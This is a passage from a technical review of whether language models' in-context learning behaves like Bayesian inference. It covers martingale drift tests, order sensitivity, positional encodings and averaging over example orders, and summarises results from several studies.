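These simulations separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is about the latent variable, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain if the latent variable were known. For a coin whose next toss has probability *p* of heads, the variance of that toss splits as follows:

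$$\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

With a uniform prior and 3 heads in 4 tosses, the predictive variance of the next toss is 0.222, of which 0.032 comes from uncertainty about the coin's bias and 0.190 from the randomness of the toss itself. Observing more tosses could remove only the first part, about a seventh of the total.

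Calculating this split requires predictions for two successive tosses. The aleatoric part equals the probability of heads then tails, which is 4/21, or 0.190. For the sharpened coin, the same calculation gives 0.110 for one order of heads and tails and 0.128 for the other, while the long simulations give zero. There may be no single answer to how much an incoherent predictor could still learn.

Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, show why the distinction between an average and a single outcome matters for decisions. Suppose one option always pays 0 and another pays 0.5 on average, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Thompson sampling, a standard method for such choices, draws a plausible average payoff for each option and picks the option with the higher draw. A program that draws a single payoff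 instead will get a value below zero for the better option 31% of the time, and so pick the worse one. More data will not help, because individual payoffs stay noisy. Mittal and colleagues prove that the total loss can then grow in proportion to the number of choices made, whereas with proper Thompson sampling it grows only with the square root of that number.

In their experiments with small transformers, long simulated sequences reduced this loss by up to 60% compared with single predictions. In a task where the program chose which data points to label, the simulated sequences led to the same accuracy with nearly ten times fewer labels.

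### Whether sequence models have beliefs about latent concepts

*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) applies this view to models trained to predict the next item. Its example is a patient answering questions about mental health. The order of tokens within an answer matters, so the exchangeable unit is a whole question with its answer. If a model is exchangeable over such units, simulating the patient's remaining answers amounts to drawing from a posterior over the patient's condition. The variation between simulations then measures the model's epistemic uncertainty.

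On this account, training takes the place of choosing a prior. Lower log loss on sequences of answers means better predictions of unseen answers, and uncertainty about those answers is the same as uncertainty about the latent variable. Ye and Namkoong call their main observation tautological and credit it to de Finetti.

The argument is sound, but "latent concept" has a narrower meaning here than the term suggests. The latent variable θ is the long-run pattern of the patient's answers, so two conditions that would lead to the same answers forever have the same value of θ, even if a doctor would treat them very differently. Similarly, a model could have a coherent posterior over what a user will say next without distinguishing two goals that the user would express in the same words.

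The argument also requires the model to be exchangeable, which next-token training does not guarantee. Ye and Namkoong tried to build in exchangeability by changing which positions in a transformer can attend to which, and reported a much more accurate posterior with 41 times fewer parameters. Mittal and colleagues, including Namkoong, later corrected the theory behind such designs. Reordering the given examples leaves the next prediction unchanged in these designs, as it does for the sharpened coin, but the simulated items can still drift. On artificial regression data, an ordinary transformer performed about as well as these designs on sequences of the training length and about 10% better on longer ones.

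### Self-consistent but still a bad predictor

A predictor can pass the martingale test and still predict badly. For example, suppose a rule predicts heads with probability equal to the share of heads seen so far. After 3 heads in 4 tosses it gives 0.75, which becomes 0.8 after another head and 0.6 after a tail. Weighted by the rule's own probabilities, these average to 0.75, so it passes. But after one toss that lands heads, the rule gives tails a probability of zero, and its log loss is infinite if tails comes next.

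Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, use this rule to separate three properties that all go by the name of coherence:

- *Self-consistency* is the martingale property under the predictor's own simulated data.
- *Bayes coherence* means that a single prior lies behind the whole series of predictions.
- *Admissibility* means that no other rule does at least as well for every possible bias of the coin and better for some.

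The share-of-heads rule is self-consistent but inadmissible, because adding half a head and half a tail to the counts gives a lower expected log loss for every bias strictly between 0 and 1. A Bayesian with a particular prior would use this corrected rule. After a single head, it gives the next head a probability of 0.75 instead of 1.

Admissible predictions can also fail to be Bayes coherent. A forecaster might give heads a probability of 2/3 after four tosses and about 0.51 after the fifth, whichever way it lands. The first prediction is optimal under a uniform prior and the second under a prior that strongly favours a fair coin, but no single prior produces both. Polson and Zantedeschi show that under standard conditions, using a single prior that excludes no possible bias guarantees both admissibility and the martingale property. Passing the martingale test alone is evidence only of self-consistency.

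### What a test should tolerate

Some Bayesian predictors should fail these tests because their data are not exchangeable. Battiston and Cappello (2026), in *Limit theorems for almost conditionally identically distributed random variables*, give the example of someone estimating an unknown mean from measurements whose noise changes over time in a known way. If the instrument is improving, the forecast for a later measurement should be narrower than the forecast for the next one. The forecasts then violate the martingale property even though they follow Bayes' rule. A fair test must therefore make clear that the items are independent draws from one source. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, stated this in their prompts.

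Even with such a prompt, nothing in a language model's design enforces the martingale property, so a reasonable test has to allow for small errors. Falck and colleagues point out that these errors build up over long simulations. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong at least once in 22% of simulations of 25 items and in 63% of simulations of 100 items. They therefore limit the length of the simulations and discard outliers before calculating their test statistics. A failure on a short simulation is much stronger evidence against the martingale property than a failure on a long one.

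The acceptable error also depends on the quantity being estimated. Falck and colleagues argue that an error in the average prediction is harmless if it becomes negligible as the number of observations *n* grows. The covariance between successive items carries the epistemic uncertainty, and they require its error to be negligible compared with 1/*n*, because the posterior variance itself shrinks like 1/*n*. With a uniform prior, for example, the posterior variance after 50 heads in 100 tosses is only 0.0024. An error of 0.002 would hardly matter in the predicted probability of heads, but in the covariance it would nearly double or nearly eliminate the estimated epistemic uncertainty.

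Battiston and Cappello give a more general criterion. At each step they measure the distance between the predictor's distributions for the next item and for the item after that. This distance is always zero for an exact martingale. If the distances over the whole future have a finite sum, the sequence still becomes exchangeable in the limit. Distances of 0.1/*n*² meet this condition, with a total of about 0.16. The sum of 0.1/*n* grows without bound, but it reaches only 0.75 over the first 1,000 items, so no finite experiment could confirm the condition by itself.

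A finite sum also does not guarantee that the current prediction is trustworthy. The sharpened coin meets the condition because its predictions hardly move once one face dominates. Its simulated future eventually becomes exchangeable, as an endless run of heads or of tails, but by then the average prediction has moved by 0.14. A test should therefore measure the total drift as well as check whether the drift dies out.

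Some violations occur only at the start. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes drift that fades after a model has answered the same question several times in a row. If researchers discard those first answers, as statisticians discard the early steps of some simulations, the remaining answers may be coherent. But those answers come from a model that has read several of its own answers, while a user who asks a question once gets the first answer.

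## Whether predictions drift when a model samples from itself

Suppose a drug company is halfway through a trial of 100 patients and has a language model fill in the 50 missing outcomes to help decide whether to stop early. Falck and colleagues use this example to explain why the martingale property matters. The invented patients add no information about the drug, so on average they should not change the model's prediction for the next real patient. If they do, the company's decision depends on how many patients the model invents. Falck and colleagues call this change in the model's prediction an "introspective hallucination".

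### How the test works

With a coin, the test has four steps:

1. A prompt explains that the tosses are independent and come from a coin with a fixed but unknown probability of landing 1. It then lists *n* observed tosses as ones and zeros.
2. The model generates *m* more tosses. Each becomes part of the prompt for the next.
3. The researchers return to the original *n* tosses, shuffle them and repeat, for 200 runs in total.
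4. They compare early and late generated tosses across the runs.

The first statistic measures drift. Let $z_i^{(j)}$ be the *i*-th generated item in run *j*, out of *J* runs:

$$T_1=\frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\left[g\big(z_i^{(j)}\big)-g\big(z_{i+m/2}^{(j)}\big)\right]$$

With *g*(*z*) = *z*, this is the average of the first half of the generated items minus the average of the second half. Its expected value is zero under the martingale property, and a negative value means the second half is higher on average. For data other than coin tosses, the researchers also use *g*(*z*) = *z*², which can detect a change in spread.

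The second statistic, $T_{2,k}$, compares the correlation between neighbouring items with the correlation between items *k* steps apart. It is essentially the average of $z_i\,(z_{i+1}-z_{i+k})$ over all positions and runs.

For a Bayesian, generated tosses are related only through the coin's unknown bias. That bias links distant tosses as strongly as neighbouring ones, so the expected value is again zero. If a program strictly alternated ones and zeros, its mean would not drift, but $T_{2,2}$ would be close to −0.5.

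The third statistic measures uncertainty about the coin's bias. The researchers calculate the share of ones in each run and take the interquartile range of these shares, which is the width of their middle half. If *m* grows in proportion to *n*, a Bayesian's range shrinks like 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the observations halves it.

Even a perfect Bayesian would not score exactly zero on the first two statistics, because 200 runs are a finite sample. Falck and colleagues simulated the experiment 300 times using a reference Bayesian model with a uniform prior for coins, and checked whether each language model fell within the resulting 95% interval. The choice of prior hardly matters after 50 tosses. In one setting, they replaced the uniform prior with one that expects a 1 only once in twelve tosses, and the interval changed by about 0.0001. So a model outside the interval is unlikely to match a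 Bayesian with any ordinary prior.

### Results for coins, numbers and patients

All the models date from 2023 or earlier. They were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Given 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the intervals when they generated 25 more. GPT-4 was the main exception, failing when the true probability of a 1 was 0.3 or 0.5. The smaller GPT-3 also did badly, but it was known to be poor at in-context learning. Failures became more common when the models generated 100 tosses. When Llama 2 and Mistral were given 100 tosses and generated 1,000, their predictions drifted steadily towards 1.

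The test is also stricter on long runs. If 25 of the 50 observed tosses are ones, the reference interval for the drift statistic is about ±0.028 with 25 generated tosses and ±0.014 with 100. A model whose average changed by 0.02 between the two halves would usually pass the short test and fail the long one. Passing the test on a short run is therefore fairly weak evidence of coherence.

The second experiment used numbers from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. This is harder for a language model because each number takes several tokens. With a true mean of −1, 100 observations and 50 generated numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The researchers left out GPT-4 because of the cost. With a true mean of 0, models often passed on short runs.

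GPT-3.5's predictions did not drift much, but they were too narrow from the start. Its generated numbers had a variance of 0.71, although the prompt gave the variance as 1. A Bayesian who accepted the prompt would have a predictive variance of about 1.01 after 100 observations, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the noise.

The third experiment used text records of patients with or without a fever and with or without a new disease. The probability of having the disease was 0.7 for patients with a fever and 0.3 for those without. Falck and colleagues analysed these two groups separately, which turns the problem into two coin experiments, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

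The researchers measured the spread of estimates using a fair coin and short runs. The rate at which the spread shrank came closest to the Bayesian rate in the larger GPT-3 and Mistral, and was too slow in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few observations. A strong prior near 0.5 could explain that overconfidence, but it would also keep the spread narrow after more observations, when GPT-3.5's spread was too wide.

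This third statistic is not very sensitive, however. Because the runs are only half as long as the observed data, about two thirds of the Bayesian's variance comes from the randomness of the simulated tosses and one third from uncertainty about the coin. The spread for a program certain of the coin's bias would be only about 18% narrower and would shrink at the same rate.

### Whether the failures refute the Bayesian theory

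Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results rule out exact Bayesian inference by these models on these tasks, assuming the models predicted as if the description in the prompt were true. They are weaker evidence against the claim that language models approximate Bayesian inference.

Small errors could explain much of the coin result. Suppose a model is a perfect Bayesian except that, once in every 500 tosses on average, it starts an endless run of ones. It would usually pass with 25 generated tosses and fail with 100, even after the researchers discarded outlying runs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the usual formula for compounding errors, which treats each token's error as independent, overstates the problem because transformers can attend to their own earlier output. This helps with a mathematical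 solution, where a model can detect an earlier mistake, but it helps less with coin tosses, because a surplus of ones looks exactly like evidence for a biased coin. Compounding errors also explain poorly the large failures on short runs of numbers.

Another objection is that the tasks are artificial. Much of the text that looks like a list of coin tosses was probably invented by a person or produced for an exercise, and a model trained to predict documents may expect the same of the tosses in a prompt, however the prompt describes them. A Bayesian who assigned some probability to this would not have to treat the tosses as exchangeable, and could fail the test without violating Bayes' rule. The use of digits does not seem to explain the failures, since replacing them with words such as "tiger" and "hedgehog" made no important difference.

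The test also depends on a model's ability to produce random outcomes, which is still poor. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for samples from 15 distributions. When a model wrote all its samples in one response, the median pass rate was 7%. When each sample came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models passed on none of the distributions.

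In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 calls, yet when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. The prompt already contained those numbers, but the model also described distributions better than it sampled from them on opinion surveys, where the prompt did not contain the answer. There, one direct estimate of the public's responses had half the error of 100 simulated respondents. Bad samples therefore don't prove that a model's estimate is bad. Bad sampling can also go undetected, because a model that always produced the same toss would have no drift and would pass the first two of Falck and colleagues' checks.

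Post-training may have made the results worse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only instruction-tuned models in the 2024 experiments and generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a cause, though the models also differed in other ways. Jang and colleagues isolate the effect of instruction tuning better by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured the total variation distance between the samples and five target distributions. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

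| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every training stage, the error rose at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Additional training on code did not have this effect on Qwen2.5. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports a similar pattern for random numbers, which became less uniform after instruction tuning in all 15 usable pairs of models.

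These results concern sampling from a stated distribution. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use examples to adapt to a new source of data, such as one person's opinions, which is closer to in-context inference. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and improved it in only 7. It did not reduce accuracy in this way on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Sorensen and colleagues then trained base models on randomly ordered examples from the same source, which rewards a model for treating the examples as exchangeable. On new multiple-choice tasks, the trained models had a lower log loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons.

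But post-training cannot be the whole explanation, because base models also failed Falck and colleagues' tests. Even networks trained only for Bayesian prediction can drift. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report what they call a very small experiment in which a prior-data fitted network generated data from its own predictions. The average spread of those predictions shrank slightly over the first few steps and then stabilised. Falck and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses with random biases. Afterwards it followed the martingale property more closely but still did not pass every check.

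A model that violates the martingale property can still give useful uncertainty estimates. In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) ran long simulations with TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tables. They saw signs of small violations, but the resulting uncertainty ranges contained the true value nearly as often as they should. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026), however, warns that repeated updates can accumulate bias in such networks. TabPFN also has two advantages over a language model: its training targets Bayesian predictions, and its design ignores the order of the rows. Some critics attribute language models' violations to positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each token is.

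### Answering one question a hundred times

Kim and colleagues looked for drift in a more ordinary task, multiple-choice questions. In their method, prompted predictive resampling, a model writes a list of up to 100 answers to the same question, one letter per line. They prompt it to treat each answer as a random draw from its own beliefs, so it should write D every time if it is sure of D, and mix A and C if both are plausible.

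Kim and colleagues could read the probability of every letter directly from the model, whereas Falck and colleagues had to estimate averages from generated samples. For each question, Kim and colleagues generated many lists of answers and averaged the probabilities at each position. In their example question for Llama-3.1-8B, the average moved markedly over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. They suggest that the first few answers give the model feedback on how varied its answers are, which steadies the later ones.

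They shortened the drift by asking the question normally several times, in separate conversations, and putting the resulting letters at the start of the list. With five of these seed answers, the early drift largely disappeared.

The researchers also trained models to drift less, using a self-consistency loss. Let $\bar p_k(a)$ be the average probability of answer *a* at the *k*-th position after the current one, estimated from several simulated lists. For an earlier position $k_1$ and a later position $k_2$, the loss is

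$$L=-\sum_a \bar p_{k_2}(a)\,\log \bar p_{k_1}(a)$$

Training holds the later prediction fixed and adjusts the earlier one to match it. The loss is smallest when the two are equal. In practice, both predictions are taken within the next six answers, where most of the drift occurs. After training, the researchers can read the model's first prediction instead of waiting for it to generate a long list of answers. The loss does not include the correct answer, so a model can minimise the loss and still be wrong.

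Training reduced drift for both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on all three sets of test questions, and adding seeds reduced it further. The effects on accuracy and calibration were less consistent. The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and TinyMMLU, a short version of a broad academic test. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

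| Method | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA calibration error | TinyMMLU accuracy | TinyMMLU calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 78.0% | 0.107 | 61.2% | 0.246 |
| List, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 | 46.0% | 0.176 |
| List, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 61.2% | 0.128 |
| Trained, one seed | 78.0% | 0.114 | 62.3% | 0.123 |
| Trained, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 | 62.2% | 0.157 |

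Five seeds improved the untrained model's calibration on TinyMMLU but worsened it on CommonsenseQA. Combining training with five seeds gave the best result on CommonsenseQA, but for OLMo-3-7B on TinyMMLU it gave a calibration error of 0.299, compared with 0.094 for a list with no seeds. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that less drift does not reliably mean better calibration. They report the trained models' accuracy only with at least one seed, so the benefit of training alone is unclear.

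The low accuracy without seeds is harder to reconcile with their interpretation that the stable average is the model's true belief, which the early answers don't reveal. On CommonsenseQA, the stable average picked the right answer only half the time, while asking each question in the ordinary way gave 78% accuracy. A simpler explanation is that asking for a varied list changes the model's answers, and the list then settles into its own pattern.

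Adding seeds raises accuracy from 50% to 78%, back to the level of the ordinary question, perhaps because the seeds show the model what it would have answered. Accuracy could hardly rise this much without a change in the average belief. Kim and colleagues argue that seeds leave the average belief unchanged, which would follow if the seeds came from the list procedure itself, but they come from a different prompt.

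### Why a stable average is not enough

Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not guarantee it. The sharpened coin, which squares its probabilities and rescales them, is an example. Before any tosses it gives heads a probability of 0.5, and because it treats heads and tails alike, its average prediction over all simulated runs stays at 0.5. But after one head it gives heads a probability of 0.80, and the expected value of that probability one toss later is 0.82. In the overall average, the upward drift in runs that begin with heads cancels the downward drift in runs that begin with tails.

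To catch this, a test must hold the earlier answers fixed and measure whether the prediction is expected to change from there. Kim and colleagues' main measure of drift does this for histories of up to eight answers, but it samples only from the most probable histories. Their evidence for improvement is therefore stronger than a flat average would be, but it covers a small part of what the martingale property requires.

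The instructions also complicate the result, because the model must draw every answer independently and ignore previous ones. A model that did this perfectly would give the same probabilities at every position, whatever it had already written, so it would satisfy the martingale property without updating on anything. OLMo is also instructed to avoid repeating patterns such as ABAB, which it can do only by looking at its earlier answers.

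Repeating an answer also differs from learning from data. In the coin experiment, each generated toss stands in for a real toss that the model has not seen, whereas a model's second answer to a factual question is not a new observation of the fact. Even an endless list of answers would show only how often the model gives each one, so the spread between lists does not measure uncertainty about which answer is correct. Similarly, if an assistant answers an ambiguous request 100 times and chooses one interpretation 80 times, the results show how often it chooses that interpretation but add no evidence about what the user meant.

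## Whether the order of examples changes the prediction

Suppose a list pairs Japan with Tokyo, France with Paris and Turkey with Istanbul. A Bayesian who treats the lines as exchangeable gives Canberra a probability of 0.05 for Australia, whatever the order of the three lines. Reordering the examples and comparing a language model's predictions tests whether it behaves the same way. Unlike the drift tests, this test needs no simulated data, so poor sampling and compounding errors cannot explain a failure.

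Language models' predictions often do change with the order of examples. Kossen and colleagues' models, for instance, favoured the most recent labelling rule. Falck and colleagues argue that this order sensitivity makes predictions ambiguous. Leon Chlon and colleagues accept that transformers violate exchangeability, but deny that this settles whether transformers are Bayesian. They have revised their argument substantially since July 2025, but every version starts with how a transformer represents position.

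### How a transformer tells positions apart

Attention by itself does not depend on the order of the tokens. An attention head scores how relevant each token is, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average of what the tokens contain. The average is the same in any order, so a network that did only this would treat "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as the same collection of words.

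Developers add positional encodings, which give the network each token's position. Some designs add a different vector at each position. Rotary positional encoding, or RoPE, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to their position, so the attention score depends on how far apart two tokens are. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to that distance from the score. With a penalty of 0.1 per token, moving an example 20 tokens further back multiplies its weight by about 0.14, before the weights are rescaled.

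GPT-style models have a second source of order sensitivity, the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose three tokens each spread their attention equally over all the tokens the mask allows. After one layer, the third token's content comes equally from all three. But the second token now contains some of the first, so after two layers the third token's content is 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. After three layers, the first token's share is 79%.

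Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that in a simplified network made only of causal attention layers, the first token's share of the influence on the output approaches 100% as layers are added, even without positional encodings. Encodings that favour nearby tokens counteract this, so the balance between early and recent examples depends on both effects.

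The mask also lets a network learn tasks that depend on order. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) trained networks with a mask but no positional encodings to reverse strings of up to 16 digits, and accuracy was usually over 90%. Tokens close together had similar activations, from which their positions could be computed. RoPE encodes only relative distance, but models that use it also have information about absolute position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces part of this information to the mask and the rest to the activations passed between layers.

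### Shuffling tosses with the count held fixed

The July 2025 version of Chlon and colleagues' work claimed an exact rate for violations of the martingale property, proportional to log *n*/*n* after *n* examples. The February 2026 version gives only an upper bound, proportional to 1/√*n*, and only for coin tosses. The researchers do not expect this bound to predict the size of the effect in large models.

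The February version also tests the effect of order alone. Chlon and colleagues fixed the numbers of heads and tails, shuffled the tosses 200 times and recorded GPT-4o-mini's probability for the next toss. The standard deviation across orders was 0.10 with 20 tosses and 0.05 with 200.

For comparison, the standard deviation of a Bayesian's uncertainty about the coin's bias is at most about 0.11 after 20 tosses and 0.035 after 200. So after 200 tosses, the arbitrary order moved GPT-4o-mini's prediction by more than that standard deviation. This comparison assumes that order carries no information, which is reasonable for coin tosses but often untrue of a conversation.

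To find the source of the effect, Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin tosses, changing only the positional encoding. They compared each network's log loss with that of a Bayesian predictor that adds half a head and half a tail to the counts.

| Positional encoding | Variance across orders, 20 tosses | Extra log loss per toss, average order (bits) | Extra log loss per toss, worst order (bits) |
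|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0000000000000004 | 0.0022 | 0.0081 |
| Learned vectors | 0.0000001 | 0.0017 | 0.0049 |
| Fixed wave-like vectors | 0.00000002 | 0.0018 | 0.0066 |
| RoPE | 0.0000004 | 0.0019 | 0.0055 |
| ALiBi | 0.000004 | 0.0021 | 0.0098 |

Without positional encodings, the variance nearly vanished, and Chlon and colleagues conclude that positional information causes the order sensitivity. But they had built these networks to ignore the order of the tosses unless an encoding marks it, so the near-zero variance follows from the design. It does not carry over to GPT-style models, where the causal mask would still distinguish early tosses from late ones.

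The other rows undermine a stronger claim in the February version, that transformers with positional information necessarily violate order invariance and so should not be judged by it. The violations in these small networks are tiny: with 20 tosses, GPT-4o-mini's variance was 0.01, nearly 3,000 times that of the most order-sensitive one. Positional encodings make order sensitivity possible, but a network trained on exchangeable data becomes almost insensitive to order. A language model trains mostly on documents in which order matters, which probably explains more of its order sensitivity than the encoding does.

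The small network without positional encodings had the highest average loss of the five, so removing its sensitivity to the order of past examples did not make it a better predictor. Its loss also still varied with the order of the sequence. As with the sharpened coin, each prediction can be independent of the order of past observations even though the model is not exchangeable.

### Averaging over orderings

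If the order is arbitrary, one remedy is to ask the same question with the examples in several random orders and average the predicted probabilities. Chlon and colleagues tried this on 200 artificial classification tasks of each of two kinds, with eight examples per task. On the harder kind, the standard deviation across orders was about 0.19. Averaging over *k* random orders reduces the spread to

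$$\text{spread of the average}=\frac{\text{spread across single orders}}{\sqrt{k}}$$

so four orders bring 0.19 down to about 0.10, and sixteen bring it down to 0.05. The measured decline matched this formula almost exactly. It had to, because averages of independent random draws always behave this way, whether or not the model is Bayesian. Halving the spread requires four times as many queries.

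Wakayama and Suzuki prove that when order carries no information, averaging a predictor over all orders never increases its expected squared error or log loss. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the orders share. If a model is overconfident in every order, the average will be more stable but still overconfident. Order is also only one of the arbitrary choices in a prompt. Wording is another, and on the easier of the two kinds of task, Chlon and colleagues reduced the variance further by averaging over wordings than over orders.

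*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a related method when the model generates data. It encourages predictions that don't depend on the order of the examples and filters out generated data that look non-Bayesian, so that the model's uncertainty can still be treated as a posterior. This makes the Bayesian interpretation more usable, but some of the coherence then comes from the procedure rather than the model.

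### What an order violation costs

The current version of Chlon and colleagues' work replaces the question "is the model exchangeable?" with "how much worse does it predict?" The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the predictions for its items, so its log loss is a sum over those items. Let *p* be any Bayesian reference and *q* the language model. For sequences drawn from *p*, the model's expected extra log loss is

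$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[\log\frac{p(y_1,\dots,y_n)}{q(y_1,\dots,y_n)}\right]=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the items before the *t*-th. The model need not be exchangeable for this to hold. The sharpened coin, for example, gives heads a probability of 0.80 after 3 heads in 4 tosses, where the Bayesian gives 0.67. That difference costs it 0.07 bits on the next toss. On the very first toss both give 0.5, so there is no cost.

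The sum covers every kind of departure from the reference, including a wrong prior. To isolate order, let $q_\pi$ be the model's prediction when the examples come in order π, and $\bar q$ its average over orders. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\pi)}_{\text{cost of one random order}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{cost of the average}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{\bar q(y)}{q_\pi(y)}}_{\text{gain from averaging}}$$

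The last term is never negative, and it is the price of order sensitivity.

Chlon and colleagues measured the total penalty on a single prediction for two open-weight models from Alibaba. After 256 coin tosses, it was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B. With four possible outcomes instead of two, the penalties were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The models put more than 99.9% of their probability on the permitted answers, so other tokens hardly affected the results.

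An extra loss of 0.020 bits is small compared with the one bit of uncertainty in a fair coin toss, but large compared with what a Bayesian loses from not knowing the coin's bias. After *n* tosses, the Bayesian loses only about 0.72/*n* bits on the next toss, or 0.003 bits after 256 tosses. Adding this to each model's extra loss shows that both models have learned a lot about the coin but used the data inefficiently. After 256 tosses, Qwen2.5-7B predicts about as well as the Bayesian does after 32, and Qwen2.5-14B about as well as the Bayesian does after 52.

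The researchers also compared the models with a maximum-likelihood predictor. For coins, this is the share-of-heads rule, which gives tails no chance if the only toss so far landed heads. The models' predictions were closer to those of the Bayesian predictor, especially after few tosses. This is weak evidence, because on short sequences almost any cautious predictor would be closer to the Bayesian predictor than to such an extreme rule.

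On longer sequences, the comparison cannot distinguish maximum-likelihood prediction from Bayesian prediction. After 192 heads in 256 tosses, the maximum-likelihood prediction is 0.750 and the Bayesian one is 0.749. If the Bayesian prediction is right, using the maximum-likelihood one adds about 0.000004 bits of extra loss, thousands of times less than Qwen2.5-7B adds on average. At that length, the observed fraction of heads matches the Bayesian prediction far more closely than either language model does.

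### Bayesian in expectation

The February version's summary is "Bayesian in expectation, not in realization", where the expectation is an average over orders. Suppose the Bayesian probability of some answer is 0.7, and a model gives 0.9 with the examples in one order and 0.5 in the other. Its average is right, so the first term of the decomposition is zero. But a user who asks once gets either 0.9, which is overconfident, or 0.5, which is underconfident, and these errors add an average of 0.17 bits of loss.

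The order of examples may change a model's prediction even when its average excess loss relative to the Bayesian prediction is low. If the Bayesian probability is 0.5, an excess loss of 0.020 bits corresponds to a prediction of 0.58 or 0.42, and when two answers are this close, the order may decide which one the model gives. An average of 0.020 bits could also come from 49 predictions that match the Bayesian probability and one with an excess loss of one bit, which at a Bayesian probability of 0.5 means predicting 0.93 or 0.07.

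Coin tosses may also understate how much order effects worsen predictions. The February version includes 3,059 yes-or-no questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence each. Averaging over 16 orders of the passages reduced the loss by about 0.014 bits per answer for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by 0.15 bits for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, more than seven times the entire loss from order effects for Qwen2.5-7B on coin tosses. The shuffles were mild, since each passage stayed within one of six bands of the original order.

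Chlon and colleagues are right that a predictor can violate exchangeability to different degrees and still predict well. In the current version, they state more carefully that a transformer can compete with a Bayesian predictor without producing an exchangeable prediction for every order. But the penalty formula holds for any predictor *q*, however it works, so a small penalty shows that a model predicts well but doesn't show that it averages over latent tasks.

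### Order effects in models from 2025 and 2026

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of reordering few-shot examples with that of replacing them. It tested GPT-5 nano and open models of up to 27 billion parameters, using ten sets of examples per task and ten orders of each set. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 across sets. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. The best order for one set of mathematical problems was no better than a random order for another, so no single order is best for all problems.

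Two points is far less than the swings of 10 to 40 points that Xie and colleagues saw in their small networks. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) also reports minor effects in text classification and linear regression, with a standard deviation across orders of about 11% of the average loss. However, individual answers can change while accuracy stays the same, as when a new order corrects ten answers and spoils ten others. When *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B on eight random orders of each input, the model answered a large share of the items correctly in some orders and incorrectly in others.

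*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) counted such changes in 18 models available in May 2026. The researchers asked each question six times, reordering the answer options, the passages of evidence, the retrieved documents or the images, and recorded whether the answer ever changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most stable model, changed its answer on 13% of questions, Claude Opus 4.7 on 17% and ChatGPT 5.5 on 19%. The least stable small model changed its answer on 62%.

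A model can give different answers to an identical prompt, so some of these changes are unrelated to order. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore repeated some questions six times in the same order. The table shows how often the answer changed on two sets of medical questions.

| Model and material reordered | Same order each time | Different orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, images | 3% | 10% |
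| Gemini 3 Flash, images | 10% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text evidence | 11% | 20% |
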